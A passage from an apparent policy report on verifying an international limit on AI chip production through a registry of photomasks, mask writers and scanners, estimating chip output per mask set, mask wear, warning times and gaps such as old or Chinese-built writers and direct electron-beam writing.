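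A match proves only that the designer has not changed the file since depositing the fingerprint, not that the plate carries that pattern or that the chip does what the designer says. The plate is easier to check, because mask shops already compare finished masks with the pattern data to find defects. Mask shops would need to take the fingerprint from the data after optical proximity correction, because the plate carries the corrected pattern. Checking the chip's function from the pattern is harder. Baker and colleagues list a closely related task, checking whether a scanned chip layout matches the code that describes the design, among the field's open problems. Inspectors also could not rely on a list of banned fingerprints, because moving a single edge by a nanometre would produce a new fingerprint.

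When a declaration is challenged, someone therefore has to look at the design. A small team of experts could examine it at the designer's premises, on computers that never leave the building, and report only whether the declaration was true. Designers already trust outsiders with complete mask data under the right conditions. Merchant mask shops handle files for competing chipmakers under non-disclosure contracts, keep each customer's data separate and limit which employees can open it. The US Defense Department also accredits "trusted" suppliers for military chips, including mask makers.

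A mask shop that leaked its customers' secrets would lose their business, but an inspector appointed by a council that includes a rival government may have an incentive to leak them. Designers would probably insist on the right to veto individual inspectors, as states can with the IAEA's. In principle, a program could replace the inspectors by reading the layout and reporting a few agreed facts, such as the number of identical arithmetic units. Both sides would first have to agree on the program and trust the computer that ran it.

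Declarations and fingerprints could cover every mask set for an advanced chip, because they cost little and reveal little about the chip's design. Expert inspections would be limited to the few sets that inspectors had reason to doubt. Designers would also be more likely to accept these inspections if they were rare.

### Would chip designers accept inspections?

Inspectors could check most of the registry without seeing any chip designs. They would count machines and plates, read serial numbers and compare records, while the patterns stayed in closed boxes. A chip designer could reasonably refuse to show its designs, because the masks for a leading AI processor represent years of work and billions of dollars of expected sales, and one copied file could give much of that to a competitor.

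States have accepted comparable intrusions into secrets they guard at least as closely. The Soviet Union refused inspections under the first strategic arms agreements in the 1970s because it feared espionage, but from 1987 it accepted them in treaties that covered its missiles. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their shape. States have also allowed cameras and inspectors near centrifuges whose designs are secret. Baker quotes an IAEA report, in which the agency said it had found no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970. The agency was judging its own record, but governments whose secrets had leaked would have had good reason to complain.

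The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel in that its inspectors visit private companies with trade secrets. According to Scher, they may interview staff, and a member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power, so its value in a real dispute is unknown. The host may cover sensitive equipment and papers during a challenge inspection.

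The parallel with warhead inspections fails when inspectors need to see a mask's pattern. Arms inspectors can count warheads without learning how they work, because the treaty limits their number. If a treaty limits a kind of chip, the evidence of a violation is in the design, and a soft cover like those used on warheads would hide it. That is a good reason to rely on mask counts and destinations as far as possible, and to examine designs only when those records are inconsistent.

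Mask shops also leave less evidence than nuclear plants. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles from work that ended long ago. A secret mask shop uses much the same resists, gases and metals as an ordinary one, so a similar wipe would reveal little.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss secret ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the IAEA's standard agreements, which focused on declared facilities. The agency later gained wider powers under the Additional Protocol, which about 130 states had in force by 2021. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In three of them, intelligence agencies provided all or most of the original information. Inspectors of a mask registry would need similar powers to visit undeclared sites, and they would probably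 also depend on tips from intelligence agencies.

Companies would also ask whether their competitors faced the same rules. During the negotiations over nuclear inspections, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased that concern by opening their own commercial plants to the IAEA. A mask registry would need the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to open their mask shops in the same way. Taiwan cannot easily join treaties, but the IAEA has long inspected its nuclear plants under a special arrangement for a non-member. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's mask shops.

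Baker thinks states will probably accept less burden from AI inspections than they did from nuclear ones, unless they come to see AI as a comparable threat. He advises starting with a limited system that members can strengthen, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. A mask registry could begin with machines, since registering them exposes almost no secrets, and add sites and plates later. But a state that expected a plate registry within a few years could stockpile blanks in the meantime, so blank makers should start keeping numbered sales records when the machine registry opens, even if inspectors don't read them until later.

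## How much does a count of masks say about a count of chips?

A count of mask sets shows roughly how many chip designs a country is making, but it gives almost no upper bound on the number of chips. One set for a large AI processor could print millions of chips before its masks wore out. Scanners are a better guide to output, because each one can expose only a limited number of wafers an hour. Inspectors could learn mainly about timing from a new mask order, since a plant needs its masks months before it can deliver chips.

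The number of masks is only loosely linked to the number of chips, because a plant can use one mask set for a small run or a large one. SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020), a presentation based on a commercial cost model, put the price of a 7 nm mask set at $10.5 million. In that model, a wafer cost 18 times as much when a plant made 100 wafers per set as when it made 100,000. These figures imply that a wafer cost about $6,000 without masks, and that the masks added $105,000 per wafer in the small run and $105 in the large one. The mask shop would receive the same order in both cases, although the large run made a thousand times as many chips.

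Some customers pay for a full set of masks to make very few chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the lithographer Harry Levinson gives the example of the 19 B-2 bombers, whose upgrade would take 19 chips plus replacements, all of which could fit on one wafer. A secret AI programme, by contrast, would print one design for as long as it could.

### From one mask set to millions of processors

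Suppose a plant makes a processor the size of Nvidia's H100, which measures 814 square millimetres and needs 89 masks, about 15 of them EUV. At 12 hours per mask, one multi-beam writer could make the set in seven to nine weeks. A Samsung engineer said at a 2023 conference that EUV masks take 14 to 18 hours (Peters and Stolberg, 2023, *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*), which would add about four days.

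A mask can be in only one scanner at a time, so the scanner's speed limits how many wafers the mask can expose. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that an EUV scanner handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and works about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, one EUV mask could expose about 590,000 wafers a year. The other masks could match that rate if the plant had enough scanners to run them all at once.

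An EUV mask would wear out before the year ended. *Mask Contamination*, by lithography analyst Frederick Chen, assumes that a plant cleans an EUV mask every 20,000 wafers and can clean it ten times, which gives a life of 200,000 wafers. It also cites an estimate that DUV masks last five times as long. Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV* reports that Micron gets "hundreds of thousands of wafers" from a DUV mask, according to Glen Scheid, who manages operations at the company's mask centre. If that means 300,000 and EUV masks last a fifth as long, an EUV mask lasts only 60,000 wafers.

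The number of whole chips that fit on a round wafer is roughly:

chips per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the chip's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For an 814 mm² chip, the result is 63 chips per wafer.

Some of those chips will have defects. If defects fall at random and average an assumed 0.1 per square centimetre, about 44 percent of chips this large will have none. Nvidia designs its processors with spare computing units and switches off faulty ones, so it can also sell many chips that have defects. A yield of 60 percent is a reasonable guess, and gives about 38 working chips per wafer.

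| | Estimate for one mask set |
|---|---|
| Wafers a year through one EUV mask, ignoring wear | 590,000 |
| Wafers before the EUV masks wear out | 60,000–200,000 |
| Whole chips per wafer | 63 |
| Working chips per wafer | 38 |
| Working chips before the EUV masks wear out | 2.3–7.6 million |

For comparison, Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025 (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026, *The Lithography Loophole*). Some newer processors need more silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two chips, each as large as a scanner can print, according to the company's launch text on SemiWiki. Using two chips per processor would halve the number of processors per mask set, but that would still be over a million.

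A 7 nm plant without EUV scanners would have a lower yield but longer-lasting masks. Fedasiuk and Torres report yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process. Even at that yield, a mask set that lasted 300,000 wafers would produce about 3.8 million chips of the H100's size, more than twice Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million. A treaty body that found one undeclared mask set would know that someone intended to make chips, but not whether they had made a hundred or a million.

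### What scanners can limit

Inspectors can calculate the most that a plant could produce from its scanners:

wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours ÷ exposures per wafer

At Patel's speed, a plant with one EUV scanner, making chips with 15 EUV layers, could produce about 39,000 wafers a year, or 1.5 million working chips the size of an H100. A second scanner would double that limit if the plant's other equipment could keep up, but a second mask set for the same design would not raise it.

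Patel uses the same arithmetic to estimate how much data-centre capacity EUV scanners can supply. He estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin processors takes about 55,000 wafers on a 3 nm process, each with about 20 EUV exposures. Adding the memory and the 5 nm chips brings the total to roughly 2 million exposures, which would occupy about three and a half EUV scanners for a year. The 250 to 300 machines he counts worldwide could therefore supply at most 70 to 85 gigawatts a year if they did nothing else. Even the low estimate of an EUV mask's life is more than 55,000 wafers, so one mask set per design could be enough for a gigawatt of processors, which Patel says costs about $50 billion.

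The result depends heavily on the scanner speed inspectors assume. ASML's newest standard EUV machines are rated at 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Assuming 220 wafers an hour would raise the limit for one scanner from 39,000 wafers a year to about 115,000. Real plants run more slowly. Ezequiel Russell, Micron's senior director of mask technology, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that printing good patterns takes more light than the specification assumes, and the longer exposure means fewer wafers per hour.

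Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, puts the real speed well below 100 wafers an hour. He started from a large order by the memory maker SK hynix and assumed that 20 of the machines would print five layers on 100,000 wafers a month, or about 43 wafers an hour. This is weak evidence, because SK hynix might have bought spare capacity or planned to use the machines for something else. Inspectors who want an upper limit should use the rated speed, even though it could overstate output by a factor of three or more.

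ASML has found a way to raise the power of its EUV light source from 600 to 1,000 watts, which could let a scanner process 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to a Reuters report on SemiWiki. A scanner registry should therefore record upgrades as well as machines, because an upgraded scanner can print more chips under the same serial number.

The formula also works for DUV plants. Fedasiuk and Torres put the ceiling for one immersion scanner at 2.4 million exposures a year, assuming it never stops. A wafer of 7 nm chips takes more than 80 exposures, so one scanner could finish at most 30,000 wafers a year. At a 20 percent yield, those wafers would hold about 380,000 working chips the size of an H100. The true ceiling is higher, because older machines can print the coarse layers. If they printed half of the exposures, each immersion scanner could support 60,000 wafers a year.

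For a country with a large chip industry, the limit is too loose to be much use. Huawei's 1.6 million chips would take about 127,000 wafers at a 20 percent yield, even if they were all as large as the H100. That is about 10 million exposures, or the full-time work of only four or five scanners. In practice Huawei would need more scanners, since they wait for wafers, break down, and often specialise in certain layers. But most of China's roughly 350 immersion scanners print other chips, so counting them all would not show how many AI processors China makes. The formula is more useful at a single site, where inspectors know which scanners are present and what the plant claims to print.

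### Why masks wear out

Intense light slowly changes a DUV mask, even under a pellicle. It can cause haze, which is made of tiny crystals that grow from traces of cleaning chemicals and gases in the air. It can also shift the chromium at the edges of the pattern, so lines print at the wrong width. The inspection company KLA lists haze and particles among the defects to look for when a chip plant rechecks its masks. The plant can usually clean the mask and fit a new pellicle, but every cleaning wears the surface slightly.

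EUV masks wear out faster, partly because makers have struggled to produce a pellicle that survives EUV light. In tests that Chen describes, one type ruptured after five hours under a 400-watt source, and another, made of carbon nanotubes, lasted 13 hours. Russell says that the nanotube type lasts fewer than 10,000 wafers and that a failed one shatters inside the scanner. Light also has to pass through the pellicle twice, on its way to and from the mask, so a pellicle that lets through 90 percent each time wastes almost a fifth of it.

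Many plants therefore run EUV masks without pellicles and clean off the particles that land on them. Chen reports that SK hynix once found as many as one new particle a day, while Micron more recently assumed one every 20,000 wafers. Cleaning also damages the masks. Micron found that even one cleaning changed the width of some lines, and that after ten cleanings some shapes printed much less reliably. TSMC found that oxygen from cleaning could pass through the mask's protective layer and make parts of it peel.

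Particles on a mask matter more for large AI processors than for most other chips. A badly placed particle spoils every chip on the wafer when one chip fills the whole field, but only a quarter of them when four smaller chips share it. Levinson says that a maker of an 800 mm² graphics processor would probably want a pellicle for this reason, while memory chips have spare parts that can take over from faulty ones. TSMC was nonetheless reluctant to use EUV pellicles, according to a report on SemiWiki, because they needed replacing every three or four days and cost more than $10,000 each.

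### Do replacement orders show how much a plant makes?

Large producers order several copies of the same mask. They need more than one to print a layer on two scanners at once, and they need spares to keep the scanners busy while other copies are being cleaned or inspected. Russell says Micron keeps such spares of its EUV masks. Levinson said in Semiconductor Engineering's *High-NA EUV Complicates EUV Photomask Future* that people make multiple copies of EUV masks that have no pellicles. In 2025 he said the industry was making significantly more EUV masks, partly because of these copies and the masks' short lives (Semiconductor Engineering, *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations*, 2025).

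The number of copies a plant orders of each EUV mask gives some indication of its wafer volume. EUV masks cost about six times as much as DUV masks, according to Levinson, so a commercial plant has little reason to order copies it does not need. If a declared plant reported 20,000 wafers a year but ordered five copies of every EUV mask, inspectors could reasonably ask why.

But the signal is too crude to measure output. A mask set can last for anywhere from 60,000 to 200,000 wafers, so a worn-out set could mean anywhere from 2 million to 7 million chips. Plants also replace masks early after accidental damage, or keep more spares than they need. The signal may also weaken as pellicles improve. In the 2025 survey by the eBeam Initiative, 57 percent of respondents expected pellicles to make EUV masks last up to three times as long.

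Replacement orders would be almost no help in finding a secret plant. In a year, a plant making 10,000 wafers would produce about 380,000 processors but use up only a sixth of an EUV mask's life, on the low estimate. It might order a few spares at the start in case of damage, but these would look like any other small order. A DUV plant of the same size could use its first set of masks for decades before they wore out, though it would have to repair or replace any that were damaged.

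Inspectors of declared plants would learn more from how often each mask has been used than from the number of masks. Chip plants have a reason to record this use, because it helps them decide when to check a mask again. Preil and Westphal (2019), in *Open issues in mask technology as EUV enters high volume manufacturing*, expected the interval between checks to depend on the number of wafers exposed, how often the plant loaded the mask into a scanner and how long it sat in storage. If members had to report the number of wafers exposed with each registered mask, inspectors could add up the figures for one layer and multiply by the number of chips on a wafer. They could then check the total against the scanners' logs. The registry would then measure output at declared plants, but it would miss hidden plants, which would report nothing.

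### Masks made before the treaty

A state could make chips with masks it already owned when a treaty began, without ordering any more. Storage does not seem to spoil masks quickly. Slides published by EUV Litho show that when an EUV mask is kept in air for a day, it collects some carbon and its protective metal layer oxidises, which changes the width of the lines it prints. Exposure reverses these effects, so printing the first few wafers largely cleans the mask. The tests covered days, not years, but a plant could also inspect and clean a mask before using it again. DUV masks, which have a simpler structure, would probably keep at least as well.

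A stored mask set works only in the manufacturing process it was corrected for, so a state would have to keep that process running or copy it at a secret plant. That is a burden, but chip plants keep old processes running for many years to supply carmakers and other customers who don't want to change their chips. The most likely user of a hidden stock is therefore the plant that ordered it, or a secret plant built by the same company.

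Chip designs also become outdated, as Nvidia has released a new generation of processors about every two years, with the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. The manufacturing process has changed less often, since the H100 and Blackwell belong to the same 5 nm family. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Nvidia moved from a 4 nm-branded version of that family to 3 nm with Rubin, and the other main AI processors were also moving to 3 nm in 2026.

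Suppose a stored design stops mattering once the newest processor has ten times its performance. If performance doubles with each generation, that takes between three and four generations, or nearly seven years. If it triples, that takes about four years. A stock of masks would therefore matter for roughly four to seven years at the current pace.

Opinions differ on how quickly old chips lose their value. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein (2026) expects the chips that China makes with its current scanners to become obsolete, and so sees little urgency in tightening controls. According to a summary in 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Patel argues that H100s are worth more now than three years ago because better AI models get more valuable work out of each one. Both can be right, because a chip can fall far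 behind the newest one and still earn more than it used to.

Patel's argument is more relevant to a treaty. An agreement that restricted AI chip production would probably slow the release of new designs, so old designs would become outdated more slowly. The treaty's limits might also stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, for example, sets a threshold of 16 H100s, which is less than half of what a single wafer yields. Under a fixed limit like that, a hidden mask set for an H100-class processor could remain a threat for ten years or more.

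A state could prepare for this by ordering a complete mask set for its best processor shortly before the treaty took effect, along with several copies of the EUV masks. This would cost only as much as a few mask sets. Members should therefore declare their existing sets for large chips when they join, and mask shops should hand over their job records for the previous few years. Inspectors could then ask to see every set in the records. This check would not work for shops that had kept no records or had destroyed them.

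### How much warning a new mask order gives

A plant can't print a new design until it has masks, so a new mask order comes months before the first chips. A common rule of thumb is that a wafer takes one to one and a half days per mask layer, including the etching, coating and cleaning between exposures. For 89 masks, that is three to four and a half months. The plant uses the masks one after another, so it can start before the whole set is ready. Cutting, packaging and testing might add another month or two, so the first finished processors would appear roughly four to six months after the mask shop delivered the first masks.

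Commercial production usually takes longer to begin. Engineers test the first chips, find mistakes and order new versions of some masks. Customers then test the processors in their own systems before buying many of them. With one round of corrections, volume output would probably begin 9 to 15 months after the first mask order. This estimate is based on typical steps, not a measured average.

Mask corrections made late in the process give much less warning. In August 2024 Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask for Blackwell to improve its yield, and that it would begin increasing production in the quarter starting in late October. Plants can shorten the wait by storing half-finished wafers and using the new mask on those, if it is for an upper layer, instead of starting again. An inspector who saw only the order for the corrected mask might have two or three months before large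 shipments began.

A secret programme could also take more risk than a commercial one by starting thousands of wafers before testing the first chips, and accept losing them if the design had a serious fault. If the design worked, volume output would begin four to six months after the first masks, instead of 9 to 15. Inspectors who visited declared mask shops every month would still have several chances to notice the order, if the shop recorded it honestly.

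Commercial mask shops are trying to deliver faster, which would shorten the warning time further. Christopher Progler, chief technology officer of the mask maker Photronics, says in the Semiconductor Engineering panel with Russell that many customers now worry more about delivery time than cost. But the wait for masks is a small part of the total time, and the time wafers spend in the plant is harder to reduce.

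The order would also show what kind of plant would use the masks. A set with 15 EUV masks can only be for a plant with an EUV scanner, while a set with several fine DUV masks for the same layer points to multiple patterning. Extra copies of the EUV masks would suggest that the customer planned a large run. Test masks could give an earlier warning, because a new plant needs them before anyone can draw the masks for a real chip. Inspectors who found test patterns for an advanced process that no declared plant was developing might have a year or more to look for an undeclared one.

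## Could advanced chips be patterned without a registered mask writer?

A new mask order gives inspectors warning only if it goes to a machine they know about. A state could avoid the registered machines by using an old writer missing from the registry, building its own writer, drawing patterns directly onto wafers, or stamping them on (nanoimprint). Old variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writers are the largest gap today, and treaty members could close it by registering them. Chinese companies don't appear to sell a writer for advanced masks yet. Direct writing is far too slow for volume production, and nanoimprint needs an electron-beam machine to make its stamps.

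### How old can a writer be?

The resolution of DUV scanners has hardly improved since chipmakers adopted immersion machines in the late 2000s. One exposure can print lines about 40 nm wide that repeat every 80 nm, and chipmakers use multiple patterning for any finer spacing. The pattern on the mask is four times larger, so those lines are about 160 nm wide there. Assist features are narrower, but mask writers from that period could draw those as well. NuFlare designed its EBM-7000 for chips with 32 nm lines, and expected the smallest features on their masks to be less than 50 nm wide.

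An old mask writer places lines less accurately. JEOL USA's *JBX-3050MV Electron Beam Lithography System* describes a VSB writer, still listed by the company in 2026, that was made for the 45 nm to 32 nm generations. The machine places features to within 10 nm. That error shrinks to 2.5 nm on the wafer, which is all the alignment error that Cadence gave as tolerable between two masks. If two masks each had an independent error of that size, the combined error would be about 3.5 nm, not counting the scanner's own error.

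The penalty may be smaller. Some of a writer's errors recur on every plate, so they cancel out between two masks from the same machine, and scanners can correct errors that vary smoothly across the field. Chipmakers also use "self-aligned" methods, in which a thin film on the sides of one printed line creates the next lines. The spacing then depends more on the film's thickness than on a second mask's alignment. The masks that trim those lines still have to line up, so an old writer would probably reduce the yield, more so at 5 nm than at 7 nm. A government that wanted chips badly enough might accept that, since SMIC reportedly runs its 5 nm process at yields as low as 20 percent.

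Old writers are slower too, because their beams are weaker. The table applies the earlier writing-time formula to five generations of NuFlare's VSB machines. It assumes 200 billion shots per pass, a resist that needs 75 µC/cm², and 50 nanoseconds of settling time. The last column assumes a set of 90 such masks, a machine that writes for 80 percent of the time, and a 94 percent yield.

| NuFlare model | Intended generation | Current density (A/cm²) | Hours per mask | Time for a 90-mask set |
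|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM-6000 | 45 nm lines | 70 | 65 | 11 months |
| EBM-7000 | 32 nm lines | 200 | 26 | 4 months |
| EBM-8000 | 22 nm lines | 400 | 16 | under 3 months |
| EBM-9000 | 16 nm lines (11 nm logic) | 800 | 11 | under 2 months |
| EBM-9500 | 7 nm logic | 1,200 | 9 | 6 weeks |

These times are rough. Older machines steer their beams more slowly than the formula assumes, but most masks in a set need far fewer shots than the example. *Technological Evolution and Future Development Trends of Electron Beam Lithography* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 30 hours for a complex 7 nm mask on a VSB writer, against 10 hours on IMS's first commercial multi-beam machine. If all 90 masks took 30 hours, one VSB machine would need about five months.

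A registry that began at the EBM-9000 would therefore miss the EBM-7000 and the EBM-8000, either of which could probably write a 7 nm-class set in less than half a year. The Wassenaar definition would be a better threshold. Its 17 nm limit on placement errors is equivalent to about 4 nm on the wafer, so a machine that only just met it would struggle to make masks for a 7 nm process. JEOL's old writer, at 10 nm, falls inside the limit. Inspectors would still have to argue about machines whose accuracy had drifted, or whose owners claimed it had. Listing every VSB writer, whatever its age, would avoid those arguments.

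### Mask shops in China

Chinese companies that sell masks are far from the 7 nm class. The best recent account is a March 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange from Nanjing Guanshi Technology (2026), a display-parts company that began building a mask shop in Ningbo in 2023. The company was seeking up to 700 million yuan (about $100 million) from investors, and the exchange had asked whether the project was realistic. The reply compares the company's progress with its rivals'. Node sizes refer to the chips that the masks are used to make.

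| Mask shop | In volume production | In trials or preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Qingyi | 180 nm | 150 nm in small volumes, 130–65 nm in development |
| Luwei | 180 nm | 150 and 130 nm in small batches, 90 nm samples, 40 nm trials planned |
| Longtu | 130 nm | 90 nm starting, 65 nm samples |
| Wuxi Disi | 90 nm | 40 nm line opened in July 2024, 55 and 40 nm in development |
| Guanshi | 65 nm, some products | 55 nm masks with customers, 40 nm line running, 28 nm writer on site |

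Guanshi compiled its rivals' entries from their public statements, some of which were already a year old. It had a reason to make itself look like the leader, but its own sales figures are modest. By the end of February 2026 it had sold masks worth 21.9 million yuan (about $3 million) in total, with only 830,000 yuan coming from masks for 65 nm and below. Laser-written masks for 130 nm and older generations brought in about two thirds of the total. The finer phase-shift masks for 193 nm light had brought in 79,000 yuan, less than half the price it plans to charge for one.

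The company's orders support the same conclusion. At the end of 2025 it had orders for 1,215 masks worth 9.26 million yuan, or about 7,600 yuan each. In its business plan a laser-written mask costs 6,200 yuan and a phase-shift mask for immersion scanners costs 260,000, so nearly all of the orders must be for simple masks. Customers take six to nine months to approve a new mask supplier, and longer for finer generations. When a Chinese mask shop announces that a 40 nm line is "running through", it means the equipment works together from end to end, but sales may be a year or more away.

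Guanshi estimates that Chinese suppliers meet about 10 percent of the country's demand for chip masks, and 3 percent of its demand for masks at 28 nm and below. It expects the overall share to reach 40 to 45 percent by 2030, but the share for the most advanced masks to stay under 5 percent. Jingmei, a mask company in Anhui part-owned by the chipmaker Nexchip, broke ground in October 2025 on a 12 billion yuan project for high-end masks.

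SMIC probably makes the masks for its 7 nm-class chips itself. None of the Chinese merchant mask shops is close to that level, and Guanshi says that SMIC, like Intel, Samsung and TSMC, gets its masks for generations below 28 nm mainly from its own mask shop. SMIC therefore almost certainly has electron-beam writers good enough for 7 nm-class DUV masks, and it must have imported them. SMIC's own shop matters more for a registry than all the listed merchants together.

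But the registry should also include merchant mask shops' writers. Guanshi, which doesn't name the maker of its 28 nm writer, received the machine in December 2025 and was still setting it up in March. A writer good enough for 28 nm masks is probably comparable to the EBM-8000, which could write 7 nm-class masks slowly. A registry that sorted Chinese shops by the generation they advertise would miss Guanshi's writer, because the advertised generation describes the masks that a shop's customers have approved.

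All of Guanshi's key equipment is foreign. It bought 31 imported machines for 1.2 billion yuan and waited 18 to 48 months for them. The suppliers first examined its shareholders, staff and finances, then sent the file to their own governments, and quoted a price only after those governments had approved. Supplier countries should therefore have a file on nearly every advanced mask writer sold to a Chinese merchant mask shop in recent years, including who owned the buyer.

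### Mask writers built in China

A mask writer that China built for itself would leave no such records. Guo and colleagues, physicists based mainly in Shenzhen, reviewed the country's electron-beam industry in August 2025. They say that research faded after the 1970s and restarted only in the past ten years, and that few organisations now work on complete machines. They name the Institute of Electrical Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the 48th Research Institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, two young companies called Jinjing and Kunteng, and their own institute, which they credit with "significant progress". They also say that several organisations are working on the technology without publicising it.

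Guo and colleagues do not report any Chinese maker selling a VSB or multi-beam writer. They single out one commercial product, Jinjing's Pharos 310, which can expose features under 15 nm and has several users. They judge that some Chinese products are approaching foreign ones, but that commercial machines lag behind laboratory results. They identify weaknesses in the high-voltage electron gun, the column that focuses the beam, and the electronics that steer it. Makers also depend on imported parts, including German and Japanese vacuum pumps.

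Global Times' *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) reported that same month on Xizhi, a machine from a Zhejiang University institute in Hangzhou. Its developers say it draws lines 8 nm wide with an accuracy of 0.6 nm, matching mainstream foreign equipment. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and its claim that Xizhi is the country's first commercial machine of this kind seems doubtful because Pharos 310 already had users.

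Xizhi also differs from a mask writer. Its developers built it to draw directly on wafers for quantum chip research, and it had just entered testing. Its 8 nm line width is much finer than a 7 nm-class DUV mask needs, but line width does not indicate writing speed. A mask writer has to cover more than 100 square centimetres in a few hours or days and place every feature within a few nanometres of its intended position.

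China makes laser writers for coarse masks. A Chinese supplier of machines that print circuit boards by laser claims, in a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing (2026), to be one of three domestic companies with products for mask making. According to the prospectus's industry overview, this technology writes lines from 50 micrometres down to 100 nm wide in production. The narrowest of these look fine enough for the 160 nm lines on a 7 nm-class DUV mask, but optical proximity correction adds details much smaller than the lines, and a laser spot rounds them off. These machines could at most write the coarse masks in an advanced set, so inspectors would gain little by registering them all.

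### Research machines that can write a mask

Hundreds of universities and institutes own electron-beam machines for experiments, and some can also write masks. Tongji University's *Electron beam lithography* describes a machine from the German company Raith that takes six-inch mask plates and wafers up to 200 mm across, and lists lithography masks among its main uses. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists photomasks and nanoimprint templates as uses of the same model. At Peking University, a Japanese machine draws lines 8 nm wide with a current of 1 nanoampere (nA, a billionth of an ampere).

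A 1 nA beam would take about two months to write a single advanced mask, assuming half of the mask's writing area of about 135 square centimetres needs exposure at 75 µC/cm². Operators can raise the current, but this widens the beam. Accuracy is also a problem, because the Shanghai machine joins and overlays its patterns to within 12 nm at best, equivalent to 3 nm on the wafer. A state could not reasonably make a whole mask set this way, although it might make a few of the less demanding masks.

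VSB machines that write both wafers and masks are a greater concern. Vistec (2026), a German maker, sells the SB255 for both purposes and recently installed one at the University of Tokyo. It is also installing a machine for 300 mm wafers at a research institute in Taiwan, and says it has a double-digit number of systems at plants that make compound semiconductors (chips from materials such as gallium arsenide). These machines are used mainly for photonics and specialised chips, and are probably slower and less accurate than NuFlare's. But they can write masks, and they are installed at sites that are not mask shops.

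A registry that covered only "mask writers" would miss electron-beam machines that can write masks but were designed for other work. The Wassenaar entry for mask making may miss them too, because it applies to equipment "specially designed" for that purpose. Treaty members could instead define a writer by what it can do. The main list would cover any shaped-beam or multi-beam machine that accepts a six-inch plate, and a simpler list would record the location and owner of point-beam research machines.

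### Drawing directly on the wafer

An electron beam can draw on a wafer without any mask, which removes the mask shop from the process. The obstacle is the amount of charge that the beam has to deliver:

time per layer = wafer area × share exposed × dose ÷ beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. If the beam has to expose half of it, and the resist is a sensitive one that needs only 30 µC/cm², each layer takes about 0.011 coulombs of charge.

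| Machine | Beam current | Time per layer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research machine, finest lines | 1 nA | 123 days | 0.0003 |
| Research machine, wider beam (assumed current) | 100 nA | 29 hours | 0.03 |
| A multi-beam writer with the MBM-2000's current | 1.7 µA | 1.7 hours | 0.6 |
| Machine as fast as a slow scanner | 295 µA | 36 seconds | 100 |

The times leave out stage movement, alignment and loading, which would make every machine slower. A DUV scanner rated at 300 wafers an hour does the work of about 500 multi-beam machines. This comparison understates the electron beam's disadvantage, because features on the wafer are a quarter as wide as those on a mask and need a higher dose to keep their edges smooth. At 100 µC/cm², each layer would take more than three times as long.

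Increasing the current alone isn't enough to reach a scanner's speed, because electrons repel one another and a stronger beam spreads and blurs the pattern. A machine needs many separate beams or columns. Guo and colleagues mention research on chips that control a million beams, with a hoped-for output of 100 plates an hour. The Dutch company Mapper spent more than a decade developing a many-beam machine for chip plants, went bankrupt in 2018 and sold its technology to ASML.

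Multibeam, a Californian company, has taken the multi-column approach furthest commercially. In July 2026 it announced an order from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan for its second-generation system, with shipment planned for 2027 (Multibeam, 2026). The American chipmaker SkyWater is an existing customer. The university will use the machine to develop the dense wiring that connects several chips in one package, and for research with Taiwanese chipmakers. David Lam, the company's founder, says that he built the technology "to operate from R&D to volume production", but the announcement gives no output in wafers per hour. Burn Lin, a lithography specialist at the university, praises the system's speed "in comparison to single-beam systems", which are much slower than scanners.

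Such a machine suits chip packaging because the wiring between chips is much coarser than the wiring inside them, and a research group may want a different pattern on every wafer. A processor has dozens of layers, and the finest must line up to within a few nanometres. Nothing Multibeam announced suggests that its machines make these finest layers.

Direct writing could still matter under a strict treaty. A wafer machine with the MBM-2000's beam current would need 26 hours of beam time per wafer if it drew only the 15 finest layers of a chip and ordinary scanners printed the rest. It could finish about 270 wafers a year, or 10,000 working processors the size of an H100. With a higher dose, and if it fell as far short of its calculated speed as NuFlare's mask writers do, it would make only about 1,000. Huawei shipped some 800,000 AI processors in 2025, so no national AI programme could rely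 on direct writing. But even 1,000 processors would far exceed a limit as low as the 16 H100s in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Under such a limit, members should register fast wafer-writing machines alongside mask writers, even though nobody seems to sell one this fast.

### Stamping the pattern

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. It needs no projection lens, and the light's wavelength doesn't limit how fine the pattern can be. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine for chip plants in October 2023. Canon says the machine can print lines 14 nm wide, which it equates with the 5 nm chip generation. An early machine went to a research consortium in Texas in 2024.

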